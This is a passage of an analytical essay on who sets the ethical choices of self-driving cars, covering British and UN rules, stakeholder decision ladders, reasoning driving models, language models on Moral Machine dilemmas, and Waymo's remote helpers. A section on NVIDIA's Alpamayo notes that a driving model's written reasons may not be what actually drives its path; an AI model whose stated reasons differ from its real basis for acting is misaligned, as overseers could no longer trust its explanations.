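Townsend and colleagues want the people affected to make the moral choices, and Reed and colleagues want legislators to set a vehicle's goals after consulting the public. The British procedure combines elements of both. Ministers must consult organisations representing industry, road users and the cause of road safety, and the consultation was also open to anyone, regardless of technical expertise. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the final statement before it takes effect. The wider regulatory framework should follow in the second half of 2027.

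This gives the principles far more authority than answers on the Moral Machine website could. It also improves in one respect on the German Ethics Commission, which had no member from a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation. But the organisations are only consulted. Ministers write the text, and Parliament then votes on whether it should take effect. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a minister could change principle 6 without anyone voting for the change.

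The UN rules also limit the public's influence. Britain helped negotiate them, and aligning with them lowers costs for manufacturers. But it means that people who wanted a higher standard were arguing against a draft many governments had already settled.

The larger problem is that the department's call for evidence did not ask how a vehicle should choose when it cannot protect everyone, or how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in safety. Many of its 39 questions were about data, monitoring and the performance of human drivers. The 2018 consultation came closer to such choices with its questions about pavements and edging through pedestrians. Stakeholders could settle these conflicts through the procedure, as some critics want, but so far nobody has used it for that purpose.

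### What a standard of conduct can settle

The standard of a careful and competent driver would resolve many practical cases. Both the Uber car and the Cruise taxi failed to meet it, and judging that requires no theory about the value of lives. Most dangerous behaviour probably resembles these two crashes more than a trolley problem, so a standard of conduct is a sensible place to start.

The standard is less helpful when two careful drivers would do different things. If a van pulls out so late that a car must either brake and hit it, injuring the car's passenger, or swerve and endanger a cyclist, one competent driver might brake and another might swerve. A court would be unlikely to convict either. The standard allows both responses because it is meant to identify bad driving, not to pick one good response. Software has to pick one, and every car running it will make the same choice in the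 same circumstances.

Principle 6 seems to require the car to choose whichever manoeuvre does less harm, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a likely broken arm for the passenger against a small chance of death for the cyclist. Under the draft, the company makes that decision, subject to the minister's approval.

The best defence of this arrangement is that nobody knows enough yet to write the comparison into law. Ministers could revise the statement as they learn from real incidents, much as courts have gradually worked out what careful driving requires of people. That is a good argument for starting with general principles. However, courts give public reasons when they develop the law, whereas a company can settle the comparison privately in its software. If ministers want to learn from experience, they should at least require makers to record which trade-offs they chose and why,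 which the draft principles currently do not do.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the UN rules that influenced the British draft. They exist in two versions. Draft UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a global technical regulation is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

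A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes Regulation 185 as a draft. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules take effect roughly one month after the vote, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

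Both versions require a safety case, a structured argument that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A maker might claim that its car gives way to pedestrians at crossings, argue that it detects them early enough to brake, and support this with results from simulations and track tests. An approval authority or assessor then reviews the case and the maker's safety management system.

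According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on these documents and on monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This suits a technology that will encounter situations no test designer has thought of. It also makes the authority dependent on the maker's account, so some respondents to the British call for evidence wanted more independent scrutiny.

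The rules provide two checks on that account. Makers must monitor their vehicles in service and report on their performance, and the vehicles must store data about automated driving. Cruise's recordings showed the dragging that its staff failed to mention, so stored data can correct a misleading report if the authority obtains it. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from May, would also require makers to find the root cause of any collision during testing. If the driving system had contributed, they would have to show before approval that they had dealt with the problem.

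Inside Global Tech reports that the system must comply with traffic laws and avoid collisions with anything relevant to safety. If a collision is unavoidable, the draft global regulation quoted by Sidley requires the system to "aim to mitigate its severity". In most crashes this means braking as hard as possible, which Uber's software did not do in Tempe. If the car can reduce the severity for its passenger only by increasing it for a cyclist, this requirement again raises the question that principle 6 leaves open.

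More detailed advice may follow. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is meant to help makers and authorities interpret the requirements consistently. The UN working party on automated vehicles was due to receive a refined version in September 2026. Common guidance matters most for Regulation 185, because a country that accepts another's approval also accepts its judgement of the safety case. If one authority approves a car whose software slightly favours passengers over cyclists, the approval could extend to many countries where cyclists had not been consulted. Britain would still apply its own self-driving test before letting such a car drive itself, so the wording of principle 6 could matter even for vehicles approved abroad.

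## Decision ladders that record stakeholders' judgement in advance

Under the draft British principles, a company decides what its cars do when two duties conflict, partly because nobody has asked the public about particular conflicts. Townsend and colleagues propose that people affected by an automated system work through a conflict beforehand, using a diagram of the steps in a decision. Engineers would then turn their answers into rules with exceptions. The paper's worked example is a care robot, but the method could also apply to a car.

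### How a decision ladder works

The diagram is a decision ladder, which grew out of Rasmussen's work in the 1970s. It has two legs. A decision-maker climbs the left leg to find out what is going on, compares the options at the top, and goes down the right leg to carry out the choice. The table follows a robot that reminds someone at home to take their medicine:

| Step | What happens | Level of behaviour |
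|---|---|---|
| Alert | A timer goes off | Skill |
| Information | A dose is due, and the robot tells the user | Rule |
| System state | The user refuses, and the medicine either is or isn't critical to their health | Rule |
| Options against goals | The robot could respect the user's autonomy or prevent harm | Knowledge |
| Target state | The user has taken the medicine, or the robot has left them alone | Rule |
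| Task | Administer the medicine and call for support, or stand down | Rule |
| Procedure | The detailed actions this requires | Skill |

At the top of the ladder, the decision-maker predicts each option's results and compares them with the goal. If two goals conflict, somebody must first decide which has priority. Experts often skip this part. An experienced nurse who sees a diabetic patient refuse insulin may go straight from recognising the situation to calling a doctor.

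Townsend and colleagues reserve the top of the decision ladder for people, who in the robot's case would be doctors, nurses, carers and patients. The robot does the rest, but the researchers also want stakeholders' advice on the lower parts of the ladder, such as how the robot should remind someone or respond to a refusal.

The stakeholders should reason behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. Townsend and colleagues cite experiments in which this made people more likely to favour whoever would be worst off. They also say that their method records what people choose without claiming that the choice is right. The veil makes this neutrality questionable, because someone who thinks a car should minimise total harm could object that it already tilts the result towards protecting the worst off.

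Once people have settled the priority, the robot can take the same shortcut from system state to task as the nurse, but unlike the nurse, it can't go back up to the top of the ladder when the shortcut doesn't fit.

### The care robot's four rules

The priorities in the article lead to four rules:

1. When the medicine is critical and the urgency is high, as with an inhaler, administer it and call support immediately.
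2. When the medicine is critical but the urgency is moderate or low, as with an antibiotic, stand off for two hours before administering it and calling support.
3. When the medicine is not critical, as with a vitamin, do not administer it, and count consecutive refusals.
4. When the medicine is not critical and the count reaches ten, call support and reset the counter.

Rules 1 and 3 are defaults, and rules 2 and 4 are their defeaters, the "unless" clauses that state when a default doesn't apply. The general form is "when A then B unless C". In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows, but here it can. If a medicine is critical, the rules support giving it now, but that conclusion no longer follows once we learn that the medicine isn't urgent.

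Townsend and colleagues consulted no stakeholders about these priorities. They present the case as hypothetical and leave interviews to future work. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists had advised only on the format of the rules, which is why the rules use "unless" instead of the logically equivalent "and not".

Consultation would probably have changed the rules. Under rule 1 the robot gives critical medicine to someone who has refused it. In England, an adult with the mental capacity to decide may refuse even life-saving treatment, and a doctor or lawyer would likely have raised this in the first interview. Townsend and colleagues mention that a real case might require an assessment of the user's cognitive state, but none of the four rules includes one.

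### From sentences to code

A robot cannot follow an English sentence directly, so Townsend and colleagues translate the rules into SLEEC, a programming language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. Each rule starts with a trigger, such as the robot identifying a conflict. It then refers to measures, which are facts the robot can look up, and gives the required response, sometimes with a time limit.

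In code, the first two rules require the robot to administer critical medicine and call support within one minute, or within two hours if the urgency is below medium. The English sentence differs from the code in two ways. For an antibiotic of medium urgency, the robot should wait two hours according to the sentence but act within a minute according to the code. If the urgency is low, the code allows the robot to act at any time in the two hours, but according to the sentence it should wait until they have passed. On the second point, the code fits the article's description of the ladder better, so the mistake may be in the sentence.

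The third rule changes too. The English version forbids the robot from giving the vitamin, but the code only requires the robot to count the refusal, so a robot that gave the vitamin anyway and added one to the counter would comply with the code.

These are small errors in an example the article calls somewhat straightforward, but a car would need far more rules. Stakeholders who approve a sentence have not approved the program engineers write from it. Showing them what the finished system does in test cases would be a better check than showing them the sentence or the program.

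### The ambulance at the red light

The same ladder can be applied to the car at the crossing. Its microphones and cameras detect the ambulance behind it, the red light and the man with the walking frame. The system state is that the car is blocking the ambulance and can make room only by moving onto the crossing. Its options are to stay or edge forward, and the conflicting goals are the man's safety and the patient's. Ambulance crews, older pedestrians, drivers and the highway authority would have to decide beforehand which goal takes priority.

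Their answer might look like this. The rule is an invented illustration, and no stakeholders have discussed it:

- Default: when the light is red, then wait behind the stop line,
- First defeater: unless an ambulance with its siren on is stuck behind the car, in which case move forward at walking pace, just far enough to let it pass,
- Second defeater: unless someone is on the crossing, in which case wait until they have left it.

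The second defeater outranks the first. If the ranking were reversed, the car would edge towards the man. The moral decision therefore depends almost entirely on the order of two clauses, which a pedestrian or a paramedic can understand in a minute. This is an advantage over an ethical goal function, whose weights most people would struggle to judge.

Rules can also handle reasons that do not simply add up. Townsend and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that the moral status of an act is often more than the sum of separate contributions. For example, the siren is a reason for the car to move if moving lets the ambulance through, but not if a broken-down lorry is blocking the junction anyway. A goal function with a fixed bonus for making way would still apply the bonus in the second case, unless someone had included a correction.

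But suppose the man hears the siren, stops halfway and waves the car past in front of him. The car waits for him to leave the crossing while he waits for it to go, and the ambulance is held up. A human driver would probably nod and drive slowly past. A third defeater could cover the wave, but the car would then have to distinguish a wave meant for it from one meant for a friend across the street.

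Townsend and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater, though people can add more later. Ten yes-or-no facts about a junction produce 1,024 combinations, of which a group of stakeholders might discuss twenty. The default covers all the others, including some in which nobody would have wanted it. It therefore matters a great deal that the default is cautious, but waiting behind the line protects the man and not the patient.

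### Norms that argue at run time

A different approach settles the conflict only when it arises. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a program in which every stakeholder has a software representative. The stakeholders supply norms in advance, and the program builds arguments from these norms and compares the arguments when it has to act. A later version became known as the Jiminy advisor, after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience.

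Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The program has five arguments to consider:

- A, from the parents: this is bad behaviour, so the home should alert them, and once they know, it should not alert the police.
- B, from the law: this is illegal, so the home should alert the police.
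- C, from the manufacturer: the company should do good to its customers, so the home should not report them unless the law requires it.
- D, from the teenager: medical use is not illegal, so B does not apply.
- E, from the home's own observations: the use is recreational.

E defeats D, and no argument attacks E. This leaves two sets of arguments without internal conflict, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The program chooses between them using a ranking of the values behind the arguments. From highest to lowest, these are legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customers' good and health.

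Liao and colleagues consider two ways to compare the sets. With this ranking, the first amounts to comparing the highest value on each side. B wins because it serves legality, so the home calls the police. The second amounts to comparing the lowest value on each side, which is health in both cases, so the two sides tie.

The program can also explain its choice by tracing which argument defeated which. After a crash, an investigator would find that more useful than a score alone. The program may also handle some combinations that nobody listed, since a new observation can defeat an argument without a clause written for that case.

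However, the result depends on the ranking and on the method of comparison, and Liao and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the ranking. They say they do not want the law always to prevail over the manufacturer. Yet if legality is at the top of the ranking and the first method of comparison is used, an argument that serves legality cannot lose, even to arguments that together serve responsibility, privacy, autonomy and the customers' good.

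The first method would not produce an answer at the crossing. The duty to make way and the duty to keep off the crossing both come from the traffic code, so both sides serve legality and the method returns a tie. People would also find a ranking harder to supply than a rule. Most can say whether an ambulance should wait for a man on a crossing, but few could say whether legality matters more than health in general.

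For a car, settling the conflict in advance seems better, because people can approve the outcome and other road users can learn to expect it. The Jiminy program might be more useful during design, when engineers could run it on thousands of simulated junctions to find conflicts the stakeholders had missed, then take those conflicts back to the stakeholders.

### Whether the car need decide morally at all

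Liao and colleagues call their program an artificial moral agent. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that such agents exist. They argue that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, and that concepts such as dignity cannot be computed. On this view, people who attribute moral agency to a car are projecting it.

Evans and colleagues still think ethics has a place in the software. They imagine a coffee machine that, without being asked, always serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about either group, but people would rightly call the result discrimination. They therefore want designers to restrict what such machines can do, to keep harm as low as possible.

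Their method for cars, Ethical Valence Theory, treats everyone on the road as having a claim to safety. A person's claim is stronger the more harm they face and the higher their valence, a weight that reflects what the public finds acceptable. A "profile" determines how the car resolves competing claims. Under one profile, the car multiplies each person's expected harm by their valence, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the lowest total.

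Whoever sets the valences can change which action the car takes. Suppose braking would cause an expected harm of 0.5 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to the passenger, while swerving would cause 0.1 to the pedestrian and 0.4 to the passenger. With equal valences, swerving is better because its total harm is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for braking. If the passenger's valence is doubled, the totals become 0.9 for swerving and 0.7 for braking, so the car brakes and the pedestrian bears most of the expected harm.

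Evans and colleagues accept this. They attribute moral agency to the designers, manufacturers and other stakeholders, and consider choosing and justifying a profile harder than programming one. One of their sample profiles protects the passenger in an unavoidable collision unless this would kill another road user, which is a default rule with a condition that overrides it. In practice their proposal is close to the decision ladder, because both keep moral decisions out of the car by having people make them earlier.

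Some details are doubtful. Valences may depend on age or gender, which German law would not allow if they gave one life more weight than another. Evans and colleagues also think that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, but they overlook non-emergency choices such as Himmelreich's left turns.

The argument about meaning is also a risky basis for stakeholders' authority. Philosophers have disputed for decades whether a machine could understand anything, and stakeholders should have that authority whatever the answer is.

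### Driving models that reason in words

Townsend and colleagues give people the top of the ladder partly because they believe machines cannot work there. Their article appeared in February 2025, and driving models that put reasons into words have developed quickly since. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA describes one that works in three steps:

1. It takes in camera images and the car's recent movements.
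2. It generates a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. At one junction, the text has the car stop for a stop sign and give way to two vehicles already crossing.
3. A second component plans the car's path for the next six seconds or so.

NVIDIA trained it on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and on 700,000 video segments with written reasons attached. Other AI models, such as GPT-5, wrote many of those reasons. NVIDIA aims for people to label or check about a tenth of them.

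In one test, NVIDIA had the model propose six paths for each of a set of difficult recorded drives. The best path was on average 0.87 metres from the one the human driver had taken, compared with 0.99 metres for a version that planned paths without reasoning in words. In a simulator, reasoning reduced how often the car left the road by 35% and its close encounters with other road users by 25%. There were only 75 simulated scenarios, so those percentages may come from a handful of cases. NVIDIA also used the model to drive a car on city streets, where it took about a tenth of a second to respond.

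Alpamayo is one of many such models. *WorkDrive* (2026), a paper on reasoning at roadworks, cites others, including DriveGPT4 and CoT4AD. These models make it hard to argue that a machine can only apply stored rules. A system that connects what it sees to a decision, and drives better as a result, is doing at least part of what Rasmussen meant by knowledge-based behaviour.

The evidence that Alpamayo can weigh competing duties is much weaker. The people who labelled its training clips chose from 15 driving decisions, with at most one about speed and one about steering for each clip. Giving way to an emergency vehicle and stopping at a red light both concern speed, so a clip can be labelled with only one of them. The label identifies what the driver did and what prompted it, but it doesn't have to mention what she gave up by doing it.

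The labellers also discarded clips of illegal driving. This is a sensible precaution, but it might remove examples of justified exceptions, such as a driver rolling over a stop line to let an ambulance through.

NVIDIA made its own value judgements when it trained the model. It rewarded the model for staying close to a human driver's path, avoiding collisions and moving smoothly, and gave each reward a weight. These weights are in effect a small ethical goal function, written by a company instead of a legislature.

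It is also uncertain how far the written reasons control the car. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the component that plans the path has access to the model's internal record of the images as well as the text. The car could therefore give one reason and act on something else in the images. NVIDIA rewarded the model when its text and its path agreed, and reports that this improved their consistency by 37%. Agreement is a good sign, but the text can match the path without giving the real reason for it.

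### Language models and the Moral Machine

Researchers have tested general-purpose language models on explicit moral conflicts, though only as text. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) tested four models on dilemmas from the survey. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52. Most models received 10,000 or 50,000 random dilemmas.

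The researchers calculated the same nine preferences as in the human survey, then combined the differences between model and human into a single distance. The median distance for commercial models was 0.9, which is the distance a model would have if it were off by 0.3 on all nine preferences.

| Model | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.7 |
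| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.0 |

Larger open models tended to have preferences closer to people's, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. Many models also exaggerated human preferences. People leaned towards saving more lives, scoring about 0.6 on the survey's scale. GPT-4 chose to save more lives almost every time, scoring above 0.9.

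bin Ahmad and Takemoto warn that the larger models are too slow for a car, which has to decide in milliseconds. Alpamayo partly confirms this, since the versions NVIDIA describes have at most 7 billion parameters, in the range where the 2024 results were generally worse. But all 52 models date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them. The distances are no guide to what a model would choose in 2026.

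A smaller distance from the survey results is also not necessarily better. Later versions of GPT-3.5 were almost indifferent to age, as the German Ethics Commission demands, and this increased their distance. Even a model that matched the survey exactly would have no more authority than the survey to decide what happens to a pedestrian.

The results for passengers and pedestrians are the most worrying for anyone who would let a language model make these decisions. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash spared the passengers about 85% of the time, and the next version spared the pedestrians about 85% of the time. Nothing in the study suggests that Google intended the change. If a regulator had approved a car running the first version, a routine update would have made it favour pedestrians instead.

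## Waymo's remote helpers and human judgement during the journey

Rules written beforehand don't help when a pedestrian on a crossing stops and waves the car past. Someone looking through the car's cameras would probably understand the wave at once. Waymo employs people who could do this. Its cars drive themselves but can send these helpers a question during the journey, and the answer can change what the car does next.

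### How a request works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens the arrangement to phoning a friend. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave more detail in a February 2026 letter to the US senator Edward Markey. Markey's office published the letter with other companies' replies, including one from a maker of driverless lorries, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). A request to Waymo's helpers works like this:

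1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, and asks which lane they close. It may ask even when it could confidently carry on.
2. Software passes the question to a free helper with training for that kind of request. Helpers do not watch the cars between requests.
3. The helper sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. She can rewind the video to see how the situation arose.
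4. She answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
5. The car compares her advice with what its sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. She returns to the pool and takes the next request from any car.

The car stays in control throughout and keeps making decisions while it waits for a helper's answer. McNamara says it resolves the vast majority of its questions before one arrives. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

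Waymo's helpers cannot steer or brake. The closest they come to driving is using a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Nobody had used this tool outside training by February 2026. Tesla's helpers may drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

Most of the questions helpers answer are factual, such as whether cones close the left lane, and Waymo has already decided what the car should do in each case. On the decision ladder, the helper works out the state of the situation, which is below the top step, where someone weighs one goal against another.

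Proposing a path can involve more judgement. Waymo's cars normally keep off private driveways, but in one of the company's illustrations a helper guides a car onto one to make way for a truck on a narrow street, weighing a householder's property against the flow of traffic. Helpers at May Mobility, a shuttle company, can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's usual behaviour, somewhat like Germany's technical supervisor.

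### What a five-second answer costs

If a remote helper takes five seconds to reply, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour will have gone about 69 metres and may have passed whatever prompted the question. At walking pace, 5 kilometres per hour, it would have gone about 7 metres.

McNamara says the average reply takes "a matter of seconds" and that the car handles collision avoidance itself. Live human judgement therefore suits vehicles that have stopped or are moving slowly. No helper will decide whether a car should hit one cyclist or two pedestrians. A helper could advise the car at the crossing with the ambulance, where it is standing still, although waiting for her reply would delay the patient's care by seconds.

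Sending the data takes little of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 2 and 3.5 metres during these delays. It covers the rest of the 69 metres while the helper looks at a street she has never seen before and makes up her mind.

### The San Francisco power cut

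On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes turns to go. But sometimes a car also sent a remote helper a request to confirm that it should proceed.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, but they sent so many requests to remote helpers at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to park and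 returned them to its depots in waves.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question every ten minutes, and each answer takes 20 seconds. That makes 100 questions, or 2,000 seconds of work, every minute. The company would need at least 34 helpers to keep up, and they would be busy almost all the time.

During a power cut, if every car needed help again two minutes after its last answer, the 34 helpers could still give only 102 answers a minute. If cars could not move until they got an answer, the queue would settle at about 800 cars, each waiting nearly eight minutes for 20 seconds of attention. Preventing the queue would take more than 140 helpers. A power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once, whereas their problems in ordinary traffic are largely unrelated.

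Before Waymo published its account, Smith suspected in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the queue of requests to remote helpers was being handled poorly. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, which makes the order of the answers matter. If the front car in a line is tenth in the queue, answering the nine cars behind it first won't get any of them moving. Smith also considered whether the cars had lost their connection or were rejecting the helpers' advice, but Waymo's account fits the queue explanation best.

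Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation from remote helpers. It said it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. A software update would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. The company also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews.

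This is probably the right fix for dark traffic lights, since the software already has a rule for four-way stops and seldom needs a person to confirm it. But it moves a decision from a person back to the software. How certain the software must be before the car crosses without human confirmation depends on how much collision risk is acceptable to keep a street clear for fire engines, and Waymo appears to have decided that level of risk itself.

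The software may also have no rule for the next emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut off the remote helpers while the cars face much harder decisions than whether to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign.

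### Senator Markey's inquiry

On 3 February 2026 Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. His staff published their findings on 31 March as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines these with the companies' letters:

| Company | Where its helpers work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
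| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | Arizona and Michigan | 150 |
| Waymo | The Philippines | 250 |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from car to helper, 80 back |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |

Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. Around half were in the Philippines, where helpers need a local driving licence but not an American one. Helpers everywhere else hold American licences, apart from a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a disability.

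The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the transmission delays a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. But that research is about people steering from a distance, and the office acknowledges in its report that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. The delay for a question and its answer differs by a fifth of a second between Waymo's American and foreign centres, which hardly matters when the car is stationary. The time a helper takes to understand the scene matters far more, but the table doesn't include it.

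Working conditions vary too. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts by day or night. May Mobility's helpers work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. There are no federal standards for shift lengths or breaks.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles request help. May Mobility said the figure was confidential and could mislead because companies count requests differently. McNamara called the raw number immaterial, partly because the cars usually resolve their own requests.

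That objection is fair when the number is used to judge how well a car drives, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number from people planning for emergencies. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 helpers could answer each of 3,000 cars about once every 14 minutes. A city can't tell how close normal demand is to that limit without knowing how often the cars ask for help on a normal day.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was drafting a law on where helpers work, their qualifications, transmission delays and reporting. Requiring companies to publish the number of requests and how long cars wait for answers would probably improve safety more than banning overseas centres.

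### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubted this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally, and nobody was hurt.

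Markey's staff asked whether the helper had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame for the wrong answer. The helper was in Novi, Michigan, so the overseas centres were not involved. Investigators have not yet established why the answer was wrong. The cars' software may also have been a weakness, since Austin's schools had reported several such incidents and Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December to update it.

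The incident shows a limit on the car's ability to reject advice. A car can check a proposed path for cyclists because it can detect them, but it is much harder for the car to check a remote helper's answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

A Waymo car could treat a remote helper's answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car is 90% sure that a school bus is loading children, and helpers get such questions wrong 2% of the time. If a helper answers "No", the probability that the bus is loading falls to about 16%, which is still far too high for the car to drive past. A second helper's independent "No" would lower it to about 0.4%. Waymo could therefore have its cars wait for two answers whenever their own sensors strongly suggest a school bus. This would take more of the helpers' time, but only in a small share of cases.

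### Tracking and tracing

The Austin car had a person in the loop, and she made the outcome worse. The theory of meaningful human control, which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons, tries to explain what such a person needs to contribute. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, summarise the two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018:

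- Tracking: the system always responds to human reasons to act or to refrain from acting. If the intentions of its controller or designer change, its behaviour changes with them.
- Tracing: at least one person, such as a driver, operator or designer, fully understands what the system can really do and willingly bears the moral consequences of its behaviour.

Putting a person in the loop guarantees neither tracking nor tracing. In a hypothetical case, a man's job is to press "proceed" when a light flashes. He sees one blurred picture, and the car sets off after ten seconds whether or not he presses. The car does not respond to his reasons, so tracking fails. He doesn't know what the car can do and never agreed to take responsibility for it, so tracing also fails unless someone else satisfies it.

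A car could also meet both conditions with no human supervising the journey. If it reliably slows down near children because its designers wanted it to, and one of those designers understands its limits and accepts responsibility for them, it is under meaningful human control.

The tracing condition is very demanding if "fully" is taken literally. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so the condition would rule out most modern driving systems. A more workable version would require someone to know the system well enough to recognise the situations in which it becomes unsafe, and to have the power to keep it out of them.

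### What automation demands of people

Heikoop and colleagues wanted to know whether people can do what automated driving expects of them. They counted the separate things a newly qualified European driver must be able to do, sorted by Rasmussen's three levels. The skills came from a guide to assessing driving tests, the rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and the knowledge-based tasks from advanced driving courses. They then estimated how the counts change with automation:

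| Behaviour | No automation | Level two | Level three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 114 | 43 to 114 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250 | 66 to 250 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 81 | 34 to 81 |

The ranges at level three depend on where the car can drive itself. A system that works only in motorway traffic jams relieves its driver of much less than one that also handles cities.

Partial automation gives drivers more to think about. At level two the car takes over 14 skills, including easy ones such as keeping a steady distance, but the driver takes on 16 new knowledge-based tasks. She has to supervise the system, remember which jobs are hers and judge when she can safely do something else.

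The second mismatch occurs at level three, where the driver may look away but must be able to take over as if she had been driving all along. Skills fade when people stop using them. A driver who once braked and steered without thinking may have to reason her way through an emergency, which is the slowest way to act. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that level three requires more of drivers than they can intend, let alone perform, and therefore fails the tracking condition.

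These numbers are rough. The count gives checking the oil the same weight as avoiding a child, and Heikoop and colleagues admit that the figures for higher levels rest largely on inference. They also had not tested the framework on real drivers. The general argument is still convincing, and the Tempe crash fits it well.

They argue that meeting the tracing condition at higher levels of automation requires transferring responsibility rather than control. Since the driver knows less and less about what the car is doing, they suggest that designers, or possibly control room operators, are better candidates to bear that responsibility.

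### Testing a remote helper

A remote helper avoids some of these mismatches. She is at work and alert, and she answers such questions all day, so her skill does not fade as a passenger's does. But a driver who looks up from a book at least knows which road the car is on, while the helper is shown an unfamiliar street, has seconds to understand it, and then moves to another car, perhaps in another city.

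The remote helper passes the tracking test in simple cases. If she says the cones close the left lane, the car moves right, and if it refuses because of a cyclist, it is responding to a reason its designers gave it. In Austin, though, the car followed the helper's answer when both should have responded to the children getting on the bus. During the power cut, some cars got no answer in time, so they could not respond to any reasons the helpers had for clearing a street.

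The helper does worse on tracing. She may know from training what her answers usually lead to, but she is unlikely to know how certain the car's own assessment already was or how much her "No" will affect what the car does. Managers and engineers wrote the question and decided how many colleagues would share her shift, so they are better placed to satisfy the condition, provided the company names them and they accept the role.

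Being human does not give the remote helper the authority to make moral decisions either. If she had to decide how long a patient should wait for a man on a crossing, she would answer as an employee applying company policy. Townsend and colleagues want the people affected to decide such priorities, and a worker in Michigan does not represent those people any more than a programmer in California does.

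### The case for and against remote help

The best argument for remote helpers is that no list of rules covers every situation. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026, because its software had learned to drive around them. If that pattern holds, engineers can automate common problems and leave unusual ones to people, whose answers also become training data.

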